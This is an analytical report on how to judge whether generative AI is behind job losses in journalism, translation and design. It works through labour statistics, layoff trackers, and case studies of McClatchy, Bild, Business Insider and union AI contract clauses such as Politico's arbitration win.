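Designers had no visible job losses by 2024, but their forecast has worsened. The Bureau expected 2% growth to 2034 and now expects a 1.7% decline to 2035. Expected openings have dropped from 20,000 a year to 16,000.

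### How far to trust the projections

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026), released in August, identifies generative AI as a possible limit on demand for some jobs in arts, design and media. But the Bureau adjusts its forecasts for new technology only where it has convincing evidence of a long-term change. Otherwise it assumes that technology will progress about as fast as it has in the past, and it warns that its methods are unlikely to give reasonable results if progress is much faster.

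This is a serious limitation for media work, where the software has improved very quickly. The Bureau defends its caution by saying that occupations have usually changed gradually, because employers take time to reorganise work around a new tool, and that it has no data on how much AI will raise productivity in one industry compared with another. Both points are fair, but they mean that a ministry should read the projections as estimates of what will happen if AI affects jobs as earlier technologies did.

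The Bureau's caution shows in its profile of translators, where it expects growth partly because computers can't yet match human translators in most cases. That may be true of a novel or a contract, but less so of the routine work that clients already send for post-editing. The Bureau advises readers to pay more attention to the direction of a projection than to the exact number. By that standard, the switch from growth to decline for designers matters more than the 1.7%.

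### Counting outside the United States

Few other countries' statistics match the four jobs so closely. Britain's official classification puts translators in one group with authors and other writers, so its employment tables can't show what has happened to translators alone. The international classification, ISCO-08, separates the jobs better. It has one code for journalists (2642), one for translators, interpreters and other linguists (2643) and one for graphic and multimedia designers (2166), but it counts proofreaders together with coding clerks (4413).

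A labour ministry can ask its statistics office for the figures under these four codes in 2022 and in the latest year, and should ask for the sample sizes too. In a country with 5,000 translators, a survey that reaches one worker in 500 will find about ten of them, and if two more respond the next year, the official number of translators rises by 20%. Averaging three years of data on each side of the comparison reduces this error but makes it harder to tell when the number changed. Where the national survey is too small, tax or social insurance records of employees at publishing and broadcasting companies give a more reliable count, but by industry rather than by occupation.

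### What has happened to the creative industries

Industry counts include everyone on a company's payroll, from reporters to advertising staff. *AI and the Fall? of the Creative Class* (Politano, 2026), an analysis for an economics newsletter, found that US creative industries had lost more than 200,000 jobs in four years, about 50,000 of them in the last year. Film and sound recording account for nearly half of the loss, and written publishing for more than 70,000 jobs. Only the recessions of 2001 and 2008 brought media job losses of similar depth and length, and this time there was no general recession.

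Over the same period, in-person entertainment kept growing. Politano treats this contrast as perhaps the clearest sign of AI's influence, because every part of the digital arts lost jobs while live events, which AI can't produce, did not. The comparison resembles the one between writing and data entry on freelance platforms, but it is weaker because live venues were still recovering after many closed during the pandemic. Viewers moving from television to social media would also have produced the same split without AI.

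Politano says it is extremely difficult to prove how many arts jobs AI has taken, partly because media companies keep quiet about their use of it. They fear a public backlash and want to protect the copyright in what they publish. Mergers in Hollywood, production moving abroad and competition from social media creators have also eliminated jobs. In publishing, the losses partly continue a decline that began decades ago. A long-term decline is a weaker explanation for the losses in broadcasting, streaming and graphic design, where employment had been fairly stable.

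The timing is another reason for doubt. Politano's four years begin in about September 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and the losses have run at roughly 50,000 a year since, with some acceleration in recent months. AI improved enormously over those years, so if it had been the main cause throughout, the losses should have started small and grown. Other causes probably accounted for most of the early losses, and AI's share may have risen since.

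### Announced layoffs

Trackers count the job cuts that employers announce or journalists discover. Press Gazette, a British trade publication, counted about 6,000 journalism job cuts in the UK and the US in 2023, at least 3,875 in 2024 and at least 3,434 in 2025 (Tobitt, 2026, *Journalism job cuts in 2026 tracked*).

The 2026 total depends heavily on how the BBC's cuts are counted. By late June the list included the BBC's plan to cut about 2,000 jobs, roughly one in ten, but nobody knew how many of those were in BBC News. Counting all of them would add more than half as many jobs as the entire 2025 total, while counting none would leave out real losses among journalists. In the autumn, Reach, the Telegraph and Metro (*Metro proposes to cut 60 jobs across print and online*, Tobitt, 2026) announced up to about 320 more cuts between them. These are proposals, and British employers have to consult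 staff before large redundancies, so the final number may be lower.

The US firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which helps dismissed workers find new jobs, publishes a monthly count of job cuts in all industries. The table's media figures come from Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*. The middle row is the difference between the other two rows.

| Announced US job cuts | January–November 2025 | January–November 2026 | Change |
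|---|---|---|---|
| News | 2,254 | 2,450 | +9% |
| Other media | 14,909 | 3,855 | −74% |
| All media | 17,163 | 6,305 | −63% |

News layoffs have risen by 9%, even though media layoffs have fallen by 63%. The news figure is the relevant one for reporters, and it doesn't yet include Business Insider's cut of 2 December.

Announced job cuts vary widely from month to month, so a single month is a poor guide. Across the US economy, they fell from 153,074 in October 2025 to 71,321 in November, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2025). In 2026 they rose from 43,994 in October to 75,321 in November. News organisations announced 431 cuts in November 2026, nearly a fifth of their total for the year so far.

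Both trackers miss small employers whose cuts nobody reports. They also record cuts without subtracting new jobs, so they count a publisher that closes 45 posts and opens 15 as a loss of 45. Neither breaks down its totals by occupation, which makes them almost useless for counting job losses among translators and proofreaders.

### What employers give as the reason

Challenger also records the reasons employers give for job cuts. Across all industries, employers attributed 28% of the cuts they announced in November 2026, about 21,000 jobs, to AI and a third to market and economic conditions, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). But many of the companies that cited AI were insurers and makers of consumer products, so applying the 28% to that month's 746 media cuts would be a guess.

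Employers can overstate or understate AI's role in job cuts. A company with falling sales may attribute its cuts to AI because investors would rather hear about a plan for the future than a current problem. Media companies have the opposite incentive, for the reasons Politano gives, and may call a cut a restructuring when software has taken over the work. Metro, for instance, said it needed to get "back on a sustainable footing", which could fit almost any cause. A count based on the reasons media employers give is therefore likely to understate the number of cuts caused by AI.

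### What news managers say

Managers may be more frank in a survey than in a press release. For *Journalism, Media, and Technology Trends and Predictions 2026*, the Reuters Institute surveyed 280 news leaders in 51 countries and territories around the end of 2025. Of these, 67% said savings from AI had not led them to cut any jobs so far, 16% said they had slightly reduced staff numbers, and 9% said they had added new roles or costs.

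These answers are good evidence that direct replacement was not yet common in newsrooms by the end of 2025. The cuts they report amount to few jobs. If all the newsrooms were the same size and the 16% had each cut one post in twenty, 0.8% of jobs would have gone. US reporters lost ten times that share of payroll jobs in a single year.

The scope of the question partly explains the gap. A manager who cut 20 posts because Google's AI answers had drawn readers away from the site could truthfully reply that AI had produced no savings in staff. The Reuters Institute also chose its respondents for their senior positions, so they are not a representative sample, and those who have promised staff that AI won't lead to job cuts have a reason to say that it hasn't. The answers are a year old, and newsroom tools have improved since.

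### Posts nobody fills

Layoff trackers miss the jobs that employers lose through attrition. For any newsroom, the arithmetic is:

fall in headcount = layoffs + other departures − new hires

Suppose a newsroom has 200 staff. Over three years it lays off 15 people, another 60 resign or retire, and it hires 35. Its headcount falls by 40, to 160, but a layoff tracker would count only 15 of those lost jobs, because the other 25 were lost through attrition.

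National figures show a similar gap. The 6,305 media job cuts that Challenger counted in eleven months are about an eighth of the 50,000 jobs that Politano found the creative industries had lost in a year. The ratio is rough, because the two figures don't cover quite the same companies and many film jobs end with the production, but a union that relied on announcements would still miss most of the loss.

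Hiring falls faster than headcount. In the example, 60 people left the newsroom and it hired 35, 42% fewer than the 60 it would once have hired, but its headcount fell by only 20%. People already in a job can keep it for years while those trying to enter the occupation struggle to get hired, so a ministry that looks only at total employment will notice the decline late.

*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (August 2026), by the Stanford researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, did not find widespread displacement across the workforce. It did find that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers.

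The Banque de France, the French central bank, reached a milder conclusion in *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (October 2026). Permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in AI-exposed occupations since late 2022, but total headcount shows no discernible fall. These results are consistent because hiring can drop a long way before headcount changes much.

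Statistics Canada's findings are the main reason to doubt that AI explains the drop. *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (Head Topics, November 2026) reports that the agency found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, and that hiring of young people had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI. If, for example, youth hiring fell by 20% in exposed jobs and by 17% in the others, AI could explain at most a few percentage points of the drop, and a weak economy would be the more likely cause of the rest. The American and French studies compare more exposed jobs with less exposed ones, so a general slowdown alone can't explain their results, but a slowdown that hit office work hardest could.

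All three studies cover the whole economy, and there is much less evidence on media in particular. The Bureau's lower forecasts of openings suggest fewer chances for young reporters and designers to enter the field, but these are projections, not counts of hires. AI has also taken over some tasks that editors used to give to trainees, such as transcribing interviews and rewriting press releases.

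The Guardian, by contrast, is creating 40 jobs that include training for newer journalists (Tobitt, 2026, *Guardian creates 40 jobs to train journalists as content creators*). These jobs probably depend on viewers recognising the journalist, which makes them harder to automate than rewriting agency copy. Forty posts are a lot for one newsroom but very few beside the 3,400 openings expected each year for US reporters, so they are weak evidence about the industry as a whole.

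A union branch can learn more from its own employer than from any of these studies. It needs to know how many people left in each year since 2022, how many the employer replaced, and how many new hires had less than two years' experience. Personnel departments normally have these figures. If the employer still replaces senior staff but no longer hires beginners, the change will be visible in these figures well before it is visible in the headcount.

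## How to tell whether AI caused a cut

Personnel records can show that a publisher has stopped hiring beginners, but they don't show why. Most job cuts have several causes, and the managers who know them best have reasons to stress some and keep quiet about others. A union officer or ministry official can still narrow the answer down with five questions about a particular cut:

1. What work did the people who lost their jobs do?
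2. What AI did the employer bring in, and when?
3. Does the AI do that work?
4. What else changed, such as revenue, traffic, debt or ownership?
5. How many jobs would have gone anyway if the earlier trend had continued?

### How the test works

Job titles are too broad to describe the lost work. One reporter may spend the week in court while another rewrites press releases, and software competes only with the rewriting. A cut may also move the work to other people. The Associated Press moved 19 US video production jobs to India, according to the staff's union (Noveck, 2026, *For the US news industry, a tough summer draws to a close*). People still do that work, so AI didn't replace those producers.

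The date that matters is when staff began to use a tool heavily. A tool that arrived after a cut can't already have been doing the work of the people who left, although managers may have dismissed them because they expected it to take over. Invoices and usage logs are better evidence of that date than a press release.

Matching an AI tool to the work that was cut requires a task-by-task comparison, which a high exposure score can't replace. Soon after the Hearst chain bought The Dallas Morning News in September 2025, the paper planned 26 layoffs. It eliminated its whole copy desk and outsourced the production of its print pages, according to Media Nation's *The Minnesota Star Tribune unveils a free live blog, gift links*. The case looks like replacement because AI is good at copy-editing, but the paper also had a new owner, sent page production to an outside supplier and was adding 18 other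 posts. To attribute the copy desk's job losses to AI, the union would have to show that software now does the checking, rather than reporters or Hearst staff elsewhere.

Employers often announce AI together with other changes. In July 2025 the US newspaper chain Gannett told investors that AI-driven automation was part of $100 million in savings, according to Poynter (2025). Gannett was also closing two of its largest printing plants, moving some papers to delivery by mail and outsourcing work, and its revenue had fallen 8.6% in a year. Without the company's own breakdown of the savings, nobody can tell how many jobs were lost to each cause.

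The trend takes some arithmetic. Suppose a newsroom had 100 staff in 2022 and had been shrinking by 6% a year. Four more years at that rate would leave 100 × 0.94⁴ = 78 staff. If 65 remain, the trend accounts for 22 of the 35 losses, and at most 13 are candidates for AI. Some of those 13 may have gone for other reasons, such as a merger. The answer depends heavily on the rate:

| Earlier trend per year | Staff expected after four years | Losses the trend explains | Candidates for AI if 65 remain |
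|---|---|---|---|
| −4% | 85 | 15 | 20 |
| −6% | 78 | 22 | 13 |
| −8% | 72 | 28 | 7 |

A branch should therefore work out the rate from several years before 2023, because one bad year such as 2020 can distort it. The 13 is a maximum only if the old decline would have continued. If digital subscriptions had begun to make up for lost print income, the newsroom might have stabilised, and AI could account for more than 13. The branch can also compare its newsroom with one at a similar publisher that makes little use of AI. If that newsroom also fell from 100 to 65, AI probably wasn't the cause.

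### Why employers overstate AI's part or hide it

Media employers may play up AI to investors and play it down to readers, and union contracts give them another reason not to name it as the cause of a layoff. The Sacramento Bee's contract says that bringing in AI cannot directly lead to layoffs, according to the investigative reporter Ariane Lange in Columbia Journalism Review's *McClatchy's post-layoff future*. Lange said the word "directly" leaves a lot of room for interpretation. The Idaho Statesman's contract forbids replacing union work with AI. A manager at either paper who blamed a layoff on AI would help the union argue that the layoff broke the contract. Laws that require employers to disclose AI layoffs may also make them more reluctant to name AI.

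Statements that are awkward for the speaker deserve more weight than convenient ones. If a chief executive tells staff in private that the company will automate core work, that is better evidence than telling investors the same thing. An anonymous denial to a newspaper is weak evidence because nobody can be held accountable for it.

### McClatchy's Content Scaling Agent

McClatchy owns 29 daily newspapers in 14 US states, including both papers with those contracts. In March 2026 it introduced the Content Scaling Agent, a tool that runs on Anthropic's Claude and rewrites stories McClatchy has already published. According to TheWrap's *More Stories, More Inventory*, a journalist enters links to one or more stories and picks up to five target audiences, and the tool writes new versions of 200 to 1,500 words in the paper's house style. It can also produce a bulleted summary, a video script, or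 an explainer with phrases chosen to do well on Google. In April, for example, the Miami Herald ran a story of nearly 1,100 words about a supermarket chain that might remove the customer scales from its stores. Eight days later it published a 212-word bulleted version with a link to the original.

Eric Nelson, then McClatchy's vice president of local news, told staff on 17 March that the company needed "more stories" and "more inventory", the trade's term for advertising space. The tool's main purpose was therefore to produce more pages from the same reporting, and it depends on reporters to supply it.

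It soon accounted for a good deal of McClatchy's readership, writing four of the company's five top articles in April, according to WNIP's *How AI Is Being Used to Paper Over a Local News Crisis*. The detection company Originality.ai estimated that AI may have written up to 20% of recent articles in McClatchy papers, as Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *McClatchy unveils Project Catalyst AI strategy after newsroom layoffs*. Detection software is imprecise, so the 20% is a rough estimate at best.

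Some of the papers' AI use is older. An undated McClatchy note to readers lists transcription and grammar checking as routine uses of AI. In 2025 the Miami Herald hired an "AI-Assisted Reporter" to oversee machine-written material, but a colleague said in July 2026 that the person was by then just reporting on real estate.

### Who lost their jobs

On 10 September 2026 McClatchy laid off more than 90 unionised journalists and media workers at 17 publications. The union said in *McClatchy laid off 40% of its unionized workers* (2026) that this was about 40% of its McClatchy members, while Noveck reports the union's figure as about 30%. The count of more than 90 excludes managers and any cuts at the chain's non-union papers.

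The table compares some of the lost jobs with what the Content Scaling Agent does. Its details come from the union, Noveck, Weaver's *The Fresno Bee slashes almost 40% of newsroom amid national layoffs* (2026) and Mills Rodrigo's *Cutting Local Journalists, McClatchy Embraces AI Content* (2026).

| Paper | Who lost their jobs | Could the tool do the work? |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho Statesman | 10 of 18 reporters and 3 of 4 editors | Reporting no, a little of the editing |
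| Fresno Bee | 7 reporters and 1 editor, almost 40% of the newsroom | Mostly no |
| Miami Herald | City hall reporter, all reporters covering Broward County | No |
| Miami Herald | The whole audience team and the only video producer | Partly |
| El Nuevo Herald | All the writers | Reporting no, translation possibly |
| Charlotte Observer | Both investigative reporters, one of them also the only data reporter | No |
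| Centre Daily Times | 3 of 5 news reporters | No |

The tool is a poor match for the work in most of these jobs. It can't attend a meeting of the Miami city commission, and if nobody from the paper attends, it has no story to rewrite. Audience teams, however, adapt stories for newsletters, social media and search, which is very close to what the tool does. The tool also writes video scripts, though somebody still has to film and edit the videos.

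McClatchy's layoffs removed Spanish-language editorial staff at El Nuevo Herald and at Vida en el Valle in Fresno, according to Salanga (2026), in *McClatchy layoffs hurt Spanish-language reporting across the U.S.* A language model can translate a Miami Herald story into good Spanish in seconds. If El Nuevo Herald fills up with such machine translations, it will be the chain's clearest case of AI replacing writers, even though the software does none of their reporting.

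The timing is only weak evidence that AI caused the cuts. McClatchy cut the jobs six months after it introduced the tool, which is long enough to learn what the tool could do. But according to WNIP, several journalists said that checking and correcting its output had added to their work, and added work would not make their jobs unnecessary.

### What else changed at McClatchy

McClatchy had money troubles long before generative AI. In late 2019 it relied more on cutting costs than on raising revenue to keep its cash flow positive, and people were already talking about bankruptcy, according to Nieman Lab. It went bankrupt, and the hedge fund Chatham Asset Management bought it for $312 million in 2020. Greg Farmer, who runs local news, told staff in the layoff memo that McClatchy had chosen for five years to maintain its investment in local reporters and that the results now required a different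 choice. Consumer revenue, mostly subscriptions, had fallen 41% while spending on local news stayed flat, Patton reports.

The decline then got steeper. Executives said earlier in 2026 that annual revenue was down $34 million and that the sites were gaining fewer than 4 million new known users a month, down from 15 million a year earlier. *After gutting newsrooms, McClatchy plans to rebuild itself around AI* (Keierleber, 2026) reports that executives told staff at an online town hall on 6 November that paid digital subscribers had fallen 17% in a year and unique visitors 39%. The chief financial officer, Joe Settineri, told the same meeting that debt payments consumed much of the company's profit.

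McClatchy has not published the staffing history needed to calculate the trend, so this estimate uses spending instead. Richard Tofel, who writes a newsletter on the news business, points out in *McClatchy, Cutting Newsrooms, Says the Quiet Part Out Loud* (2026) that flat spending was in effect a cut, because prices rose by a bit over 20% in those five years. The same money therefore bought about 17% less, a decline of just under 4% a year. If the more than 90 people laid off were 30–40% of the union's members, the union had very roughly 225 to 300 members before the layoffs, and a 4% decline would remove 9 to 12 a year. The trend therefore explains only a small part of the September cuts, and the remaining 80 or so would be due to some combination of AI and the worsening finances.

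### How each side explains the layoffs

An unnamed person close to the McClatchy executives' decision told The New York Times that the layoffs were not about AI but about "business performance in some areas". Farmer's memo similarly said the company could not keep investing where subscriber interest did not support it. Earlier in the year McClatchy said it had 35 more reporter posts than a year before, which would be odd if it planned to replace reporters with its new tool. A negotiator for the company also told the Sacramento union that the tool lets journalists spend more time on original reporting, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Erroneous AI* (2026).

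That promise is hard to reconcile with dismissing investigative reporters. The union accuses McClatchy of replacing its members' work with AI, and Josh Tehee, who co-chairs the union at the Fresno Bee, worries that the cuts are part of a push to have AI write the city's news. Lange argues more cautiously that AI is clearly part of the plan because the company has invested so much in it.

The November town hall strengthened the union's case. Jeff Dorsey, the chief operating officer, described a restructuring called Project Catalyst that would create an "AI-native operating model", take repetitive tasks away from people and automate "non-core as well as core functions". The company is also launching four websites, on crime, coastal life, the outdoors and college sport, that carry AI-generated articles and sponsored content. The meeting was off the record, and Nieman Lab obtained the audio,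 so the executives were not trying to impress investors. But they were describing future plans two months after the layoffs, so their remarks are much better evidence about the next round of cuts than about September's.

McClatchy's account of its finances also looks inconsistent. In reply to a formal request for information, it told the Idaho union that the layoffs were not due to an inability to pay wages. But in November Dorsey said that Project Catalyst could provide cash "to keep the business afloat". The likely reason for the denial is that US labour law may require an employer that pleads inability to pay in bargaining to show the union its accounts. McClatchy could therefore be short of money and still deny being unable to pay, so the denial doesn't prove that AI was the real reason for the layoffs.

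Tofel blames the owners and expects each round of cuts to drive away more readers and lead to another round. His account explains why McClatchy dismissed the reporters whose work subscribers can't get elsewhere. Neither AI nor the company's appeal to subscriber interest explains that choice very well.

This evidence suggests that AI directly replaced few of the people McClatchy dismissed in September, and that those few most plausibly worked in the audience team. Falling revenue explains more of the cuts. Mills Rodrigo raises a less direct possibility, that the company cut reporters partly to spend on AI. To test this, the unions should ask for the budgets for the Content Scaling Agent and Project Catalyst.

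New evidence may change this conclusion. Bryan Clark, a columnist laid off by the Idaho Statesman, said the union would go to arbitration quickly if AI took over the lost work. To prove that AI had taken it over, the union would need a count of the paper's stories on each subject before and after September, showing which ones the AI tool produced.

### Bild and Business Insider

Axel Springer, which owns Business Insider, also publishes Bild, Germany's best-selling newspaper. Bild's management was unusual in naming the jobs that AI would take. In February 2023 Axel Springer's chief executive, Mathias Döpfner, told staff to expect significant cuts in production, layout, proofreading and administration, but none among reporters. In June the rival Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung reported on an email from managers to Bild's staff. It said that Bild would part with colleagues whose tasks AI or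 automated processes could do, and that roles including page editor, proofreader and photo editor would no longer exist in their current form.

AI does this kind of work well, and the statement was an awkward one for Bild to make. The date is the weak point, because ChatGPT was seven months old and Bild was announcing what it expected AI to do, not what a tool already did. Bild was also in the middle of a €100 million savings programme and was reducing its regional editions from 18 to 12. The company attributed the widely reported 200 or so redundancies to the regional reorganisation, and expected AI cuts to come on top of them. People who say Bild replaced 200 staff with AI are combining two separate announcements.

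Bild went ahead with the restructuring and launched a chatbot for its readers later that year. In December 2023 Axel Springer agreed to license its journalism to OpenAI. The Bild case is good evidence that a publisher intended to replace proofreaders, but there seems to be no public count of how many left or how much of their work software took over.

Lost search traffic explains Business Insider's 21% staff cut in May 2025 better than employees' use of a general-purpose chatbot does. Barbara Peng, then the chief executive, was closing most of the site's shopping-recommendation business, which relied heavily on search traffic. Her memo to staff about the layoffs also announced a move into live events and a plan to go "all-in on AI", and said most employees already used ChatGPT. Many readers of the memo concluded that ChatGPT was replacing journalists.

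It is less clear how many of those visits were lost because of AI. Visits to Business Insider from search fell 55% between April 2022 and April 2025, according to figures from the analytics company Similarweb that The Wall Street Journal published in June 2025. Google launched AI Overviews in the United States in May 2024, two years into that period. Changes to Google's ranking rules probably explain some of the early decline.

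The cut did not stabilise the site, which went through three more rounds of layoffs in 2026. A contract clause that banned replacing staff with AI might have protected Bild's proofreaders, but it would not have protected Business Insider's shopping writers, because their own company had not replaced them with software.

### Do AI search summaries reduce traffic?

Some of the best evidence on how AI summaries affect clicks comes from a Pew Research Center study published in July 2025, which followed the web browsing of 900 US adults that March. When a Google search produced an AI summary, people clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits, compared with 15% when it didn't. They clicked on a link inside the summary in only 1% of visits.

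Clicks nearly halved, but this overstates the effect of the summaries, because Google tends to show them for questions, and people who ask a simple question may click less anyway. Google also disputed the study's methods. The summaries appeared in only 18% of searches at the time, so even if they caused the whole difference, total clicks would have fallen by about 8% (0.18 × 47%).

Later falls were larger. Google search sent about a third less traffic to news sites in November 2025 than a year earlier, according to figures from the analytics company Chartbeat in the Reuters Institute's trends report for 2026. By then Google was showing its summaries on more searches, but people were also asking chatbots instead of searching, and other changes at Google may have contributed.

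Publishers blame AI for larger losses. McClatchy's chief executive, Tony Hunter, told staff that changes at Google had cut traffic to the company's papers by 40%. He attributed 20 points to people using AI "answer engines" instead of Google and another 20 to AI summaries, according to Straight Arrow's *Frenemies?*. The Pew figures allow a rough check. If fewer searches had already reduced traffic from 100 to 80, the summaries would have to remove a quarter of the remainder. At Pew's rate, they would need to appear in about 54% of the searches that lead to McClatchy's sites. That is possible in 2026, but it leaves no room for any other cause, and papers that lose reporters usually lose readers too. McClatchy is also suing Google's parent company over online advertising, so Hunter has an incentive to give a high figure. Google says its AI features prominently show links to sites across the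 web.

Better evidence may come from Britain, where new rules led Google to let some publishers opt out of its AI features in 2026. Researchers could compare traffic to sites that got the option early with traffic to similar sites that didn't. This comparison would still miss part of the effect, because Google can use other publishers' articles to answer the same question when one publisher opts out.

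### When lost traffic counts as displacement

Cuts that follow from AI search count as displacement, but they should be a separate line from replacement, because an employer can agree not to replace staff but can't agree to bring readers back. Only part of each cut belongs there, and a rough estimate is:

jobs lost to AI search = jobs cut for lack of revenue × share of the revenue loss due to lost traffic × share of the traffic loss due to AI

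Suppose a publisher cuts 90 jobs because revenue has fallen, and lost traffic accounts for 40% of the fall. If AI search caused half of the lost traffic, it accounts for 90 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 18 of the job cuts. If it caused all of the lost traffic, as Hunter believes, it accounts for 36. These shares are invented, but they show that "AI took our traffic" can be true even when AI caused only a minority of the layoffs.

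AI Overviews probably account for a modest share of McClatchy's 41% fall in consumer revenue. The fall built up over five years, and AI Overviews existed for less than half of that time. Subscriptions also depend on search less directly than advertising does, though a site that loses visitors has fewer people to turn into subscribers.

The Washington Post's February 2026 layoffs fell heavily on its sports, local and foreign desks, and its executive editor, Matt Murray, cited a steep decline in online traffic, according to Pew Research Center's *Washington Post implements mass layoffs* (2026). Comparing the laid-off workers' tasks with what AI tools can do would suggest that AI did not cause such a cut, so testing the traffic explanation requires different records.

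Google Search Console, a free service, shows publishers how often their pages appeared in search results and how often people clicked. If a newspaper's pages appeared as often as before but drew far fewer clicks, AI summaries are the most likely cause, especially if explainers and product reviews lost more clicks than breaking news. If the pages also appeared less often, people may be searching less, perhaps because they ask a chatbot instead, or Google may be ranking the site lower. A union can ask the publisher for the monthly figures from 2023 onwards, split by type of article.

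## What unions and employers can agree on

A publisher's collective agreement, the binding contract between employer and union on pay and working conditions, largely determines whether the publisher has to answer such a request or warn its staff before bringing in an AI tool. The NewsGuild, the biggest US news union, had 85 to 90 contracts with explicit AI provisions by July 2026, according to Axios' *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning* (2026). An earlier count in NewsGuild's *Guild members are winning strong protections from employer-pushed AI* was just over three dozen. Anyone drafting a clause can search Kresge's *Negotiating Tech* (2025), an inventory of technology provisions from more than 175 US agreements.

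Two contracts are public in enough detail to follow clause by clause: the Politico contract (Washington-Baltimore News Guild, 2024) and the Associated Press (AP) contract, whose job security terms are in News Media Guild's *Article 6* (2024). Both expire in January 2027.

### What counts as AI

The AP must give its union six months' notice before it installs automation that would reduce staff, but the notice clause expressly excludes generative AI. A separate paragraph limits what the AP may do with generative AI but sets no notice period.

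The AI article in Politico's union contract does not define AI. Politico must give notice of new AI technology that will "materially and substantively impact" union members' duties, which leaves room to argue that a tool is only a small change. Some McClatchy contracts leave similar room because they require notice of a "major technological change". According to TheWrap, McClatchy executives called the Content Scaling Agent "Grammarly on steroids", which makes it sound like an upgrade to a spelling checker.

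The labelling rule in the union contract at Ziff Davis, which owns Mashable and PC Mag, covers any use of AI to "create, curate, or modify, in whole or in part" content that appears alongside union members' bylined work. The rule will still apply when the software changes, because it depends on what the company does with the tool rather than how the tool works. It would not cover AI that draws up rotas or rates employees, so a union worried about those uses would have to name them.

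### Advance notice

Many NewsGuild contracts require notice of new technology, normally 30 days, according to Mills Rodrigo. At the Sacramento Bee, the newsroom learned about the Content Scaling Agent only when an editor asked a reporter to check an AI summary of the reporter's own story. Unions at the Bee, the Miami Herald, the Kansas City Star, the Idaho Statesman and McClatchy's four Washington State papers filed grievances, formal complaints that the employer has broken the contract.

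A breach of a notice clause is fairly easy to prove because the dates are on record. It is hard to repair, though, because the tool may have been running for a year by the time a grievance reaches an arbitrator. The notice clauses also did not prevent the layoffs that McClatchy made in September, about five months after the first grievances.

Thirty days' notice is short if the union has to spend it finding out what the tool does. Some McClatchy unions complained of "limited information and mixed messaging" about the product. A union can ask for a clause requiring the notice to include details such as the tasks the tool will do, who does them now and how much the company expects to save.

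### Bargaining over effects

Politico must give 60 days' notice and, if the union asks, bargain in good faith over the tool's effects. This is known in US labour relations as "effects bargaining", in which the employer negotiates over the consequences of a decision but keeps the right to make it. If the two sides can't agree within the 60 days, Politico may go ahead with its final proposal, so the union can delay the tool but not veto it. Staff at EdSource, a Californian education news site, have demanded a veto, under which both the union and management would have to approve generative AI tools, according to the Columbia Journalism Review's *Fighting the Machine* (2026).

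Politico didn't follow even this modest procedure. In August 2024 its union, the PEN Guild, began filing grievances over two AI products. Live Summaries put AI-written coverage of the Democratic National Convention, and later of the vice-presidential debate, near the top of the homepage. The Capitol AI Report-Builder generated 500-word policy reports, citing journalists' articles, for subscribers to Politico's professional service. No editor checked the output of either product.

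An arbitrator ruled for the union on 26 November 2025. According to NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025), the arbitrator found that Politico had given no notice or chance to bargain, and had ignored the contract's requirement of human oversight. The summaries contained factual errors that Politico left uncorrected, and the reports contained "glaring errors". After months of talks over the remedy, Politico agreed to shut down the report-builder and never revive the summaries, according to NewsGuild's *VICTORY*.

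The ruling showed that a publisher can lose an AI product by ignoring its contract. But it took 15 months, and by then the convention was long over. The Politico contract also bars an arbitrator from adding to its terms, so Politico could probably have launched both tools over the union's objections if it had given notice, bargained for 60 days and assigned an editor to check the output.

The arbitrator based part of the decision on the quality of the tools in 2024, writing that AI, as Politico used it, "cannot yet rival the hallmarks of human output". Better software would weaken that argument but not the finding on notice.

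### Limits on layoffs

Job protection clauses vary a good deal in what they cover:

| Employer | What the clause rules out |
|---|---|
| Associated Press | Using generative AI to enable a layoff or eliminate a union position |
| The New Republic | AI-caused layoffs or pay cuts, and using AI to fill vacancies |
| Ziff Davis | Layoffs or cuts in base pay as a result of generative AI |
| ABC News | Layoffs of current employees due to generative AI |
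| Politico | AI-caused layoffs in the first 15 months of a three-year contract |

Nieman Lab reported the terms for Ziff Davis, and CJR reported those for ABC News. The New Republic's clause is the only one of the five that expressly bars the use of AI to fill a vacancy, so it limits job losses through attrition. Politico instead promises to try to make AI-related cuts by attrition, which protects current staff but not the people it would have hired. The ban on AI layoffs expired at the end of April 2025, seven months before the arbitrator ruled.

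These clauses matter most when an employer has already promised the same thing informally. In August 2023 the publisher G/O Media laid off the four-person team of Gizmodo en Español, a Spanish-language technology site, and replaced it with AI translation. A month earlier its chief executive had said the company would not use AI to replace staff, according to Poynter (2023). The contract the union had ratified the year before had no AI clause, so the union could only ask the company to reopen talks.

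A ban can also leave out the most exposed jobs. The Seattle Times has agreed that AI won't interview sources or write stories, but its union picketed in September 2026 because copy editors and photographers have no such guarantee (Kaste, 2026, *Seattle Times journalists picket over AI, calling for job protections*). Copy editors need the guarantee more than reporters do because AI does copy editing well.

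The main weakness of all these clauses is that the union must prove AI caused the job losses. The AP's clause is among the strongest on paper, yet the AP has kept cutting US staff. In April 2026 it offered buyouts (payments for leaving voluntarily) as it moved away from its traditional focus on newspapers. The union counted more than 120 offers (Bauder and Lichtenberg, 2026). It also accused the AP of ignoring a request to bargain over AI after telling staff that big changes were coming (The Maine Wire, 2026). To win a case over the buyouts, the union would have to show that generative AI had allowed the AP to eliminate particular posts.

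The AI clause doesn't help when an employer gives the work to other people. In November the AP announced plans to cut eight US photo editing jobs and hire replacements in India. The union says the move violates other terms of the contract and wants an arbitrator to rule on it (Katz, 2026, *AP News Labor Group Blasts Agency's Photo Layoffs in Move to India*).

A union could ask for a clause that shifts the burden of proof to the employer. For example, if the employer gives a dismissed person's main tasks to AI within a year, the layoff would count as AI-caused unless the employer could show another reason. Employers will resist this, but they can accept it more easily than a total ban because it still lets them cut jobs when revenue falls.

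### Retraining and redeployment

At Politico, a union member who faces an AI-caused layoff can retrain at the company's expense for a new or open union position, "where practicable", and gets first consideration for it. The AP's older automation clause is more precise. Displaced staff with at least five years' service get three to six months of paid training if they lack the skills for a related job. Those who choose to leave instead can get up to $10,000 towards tuition elsewhere.

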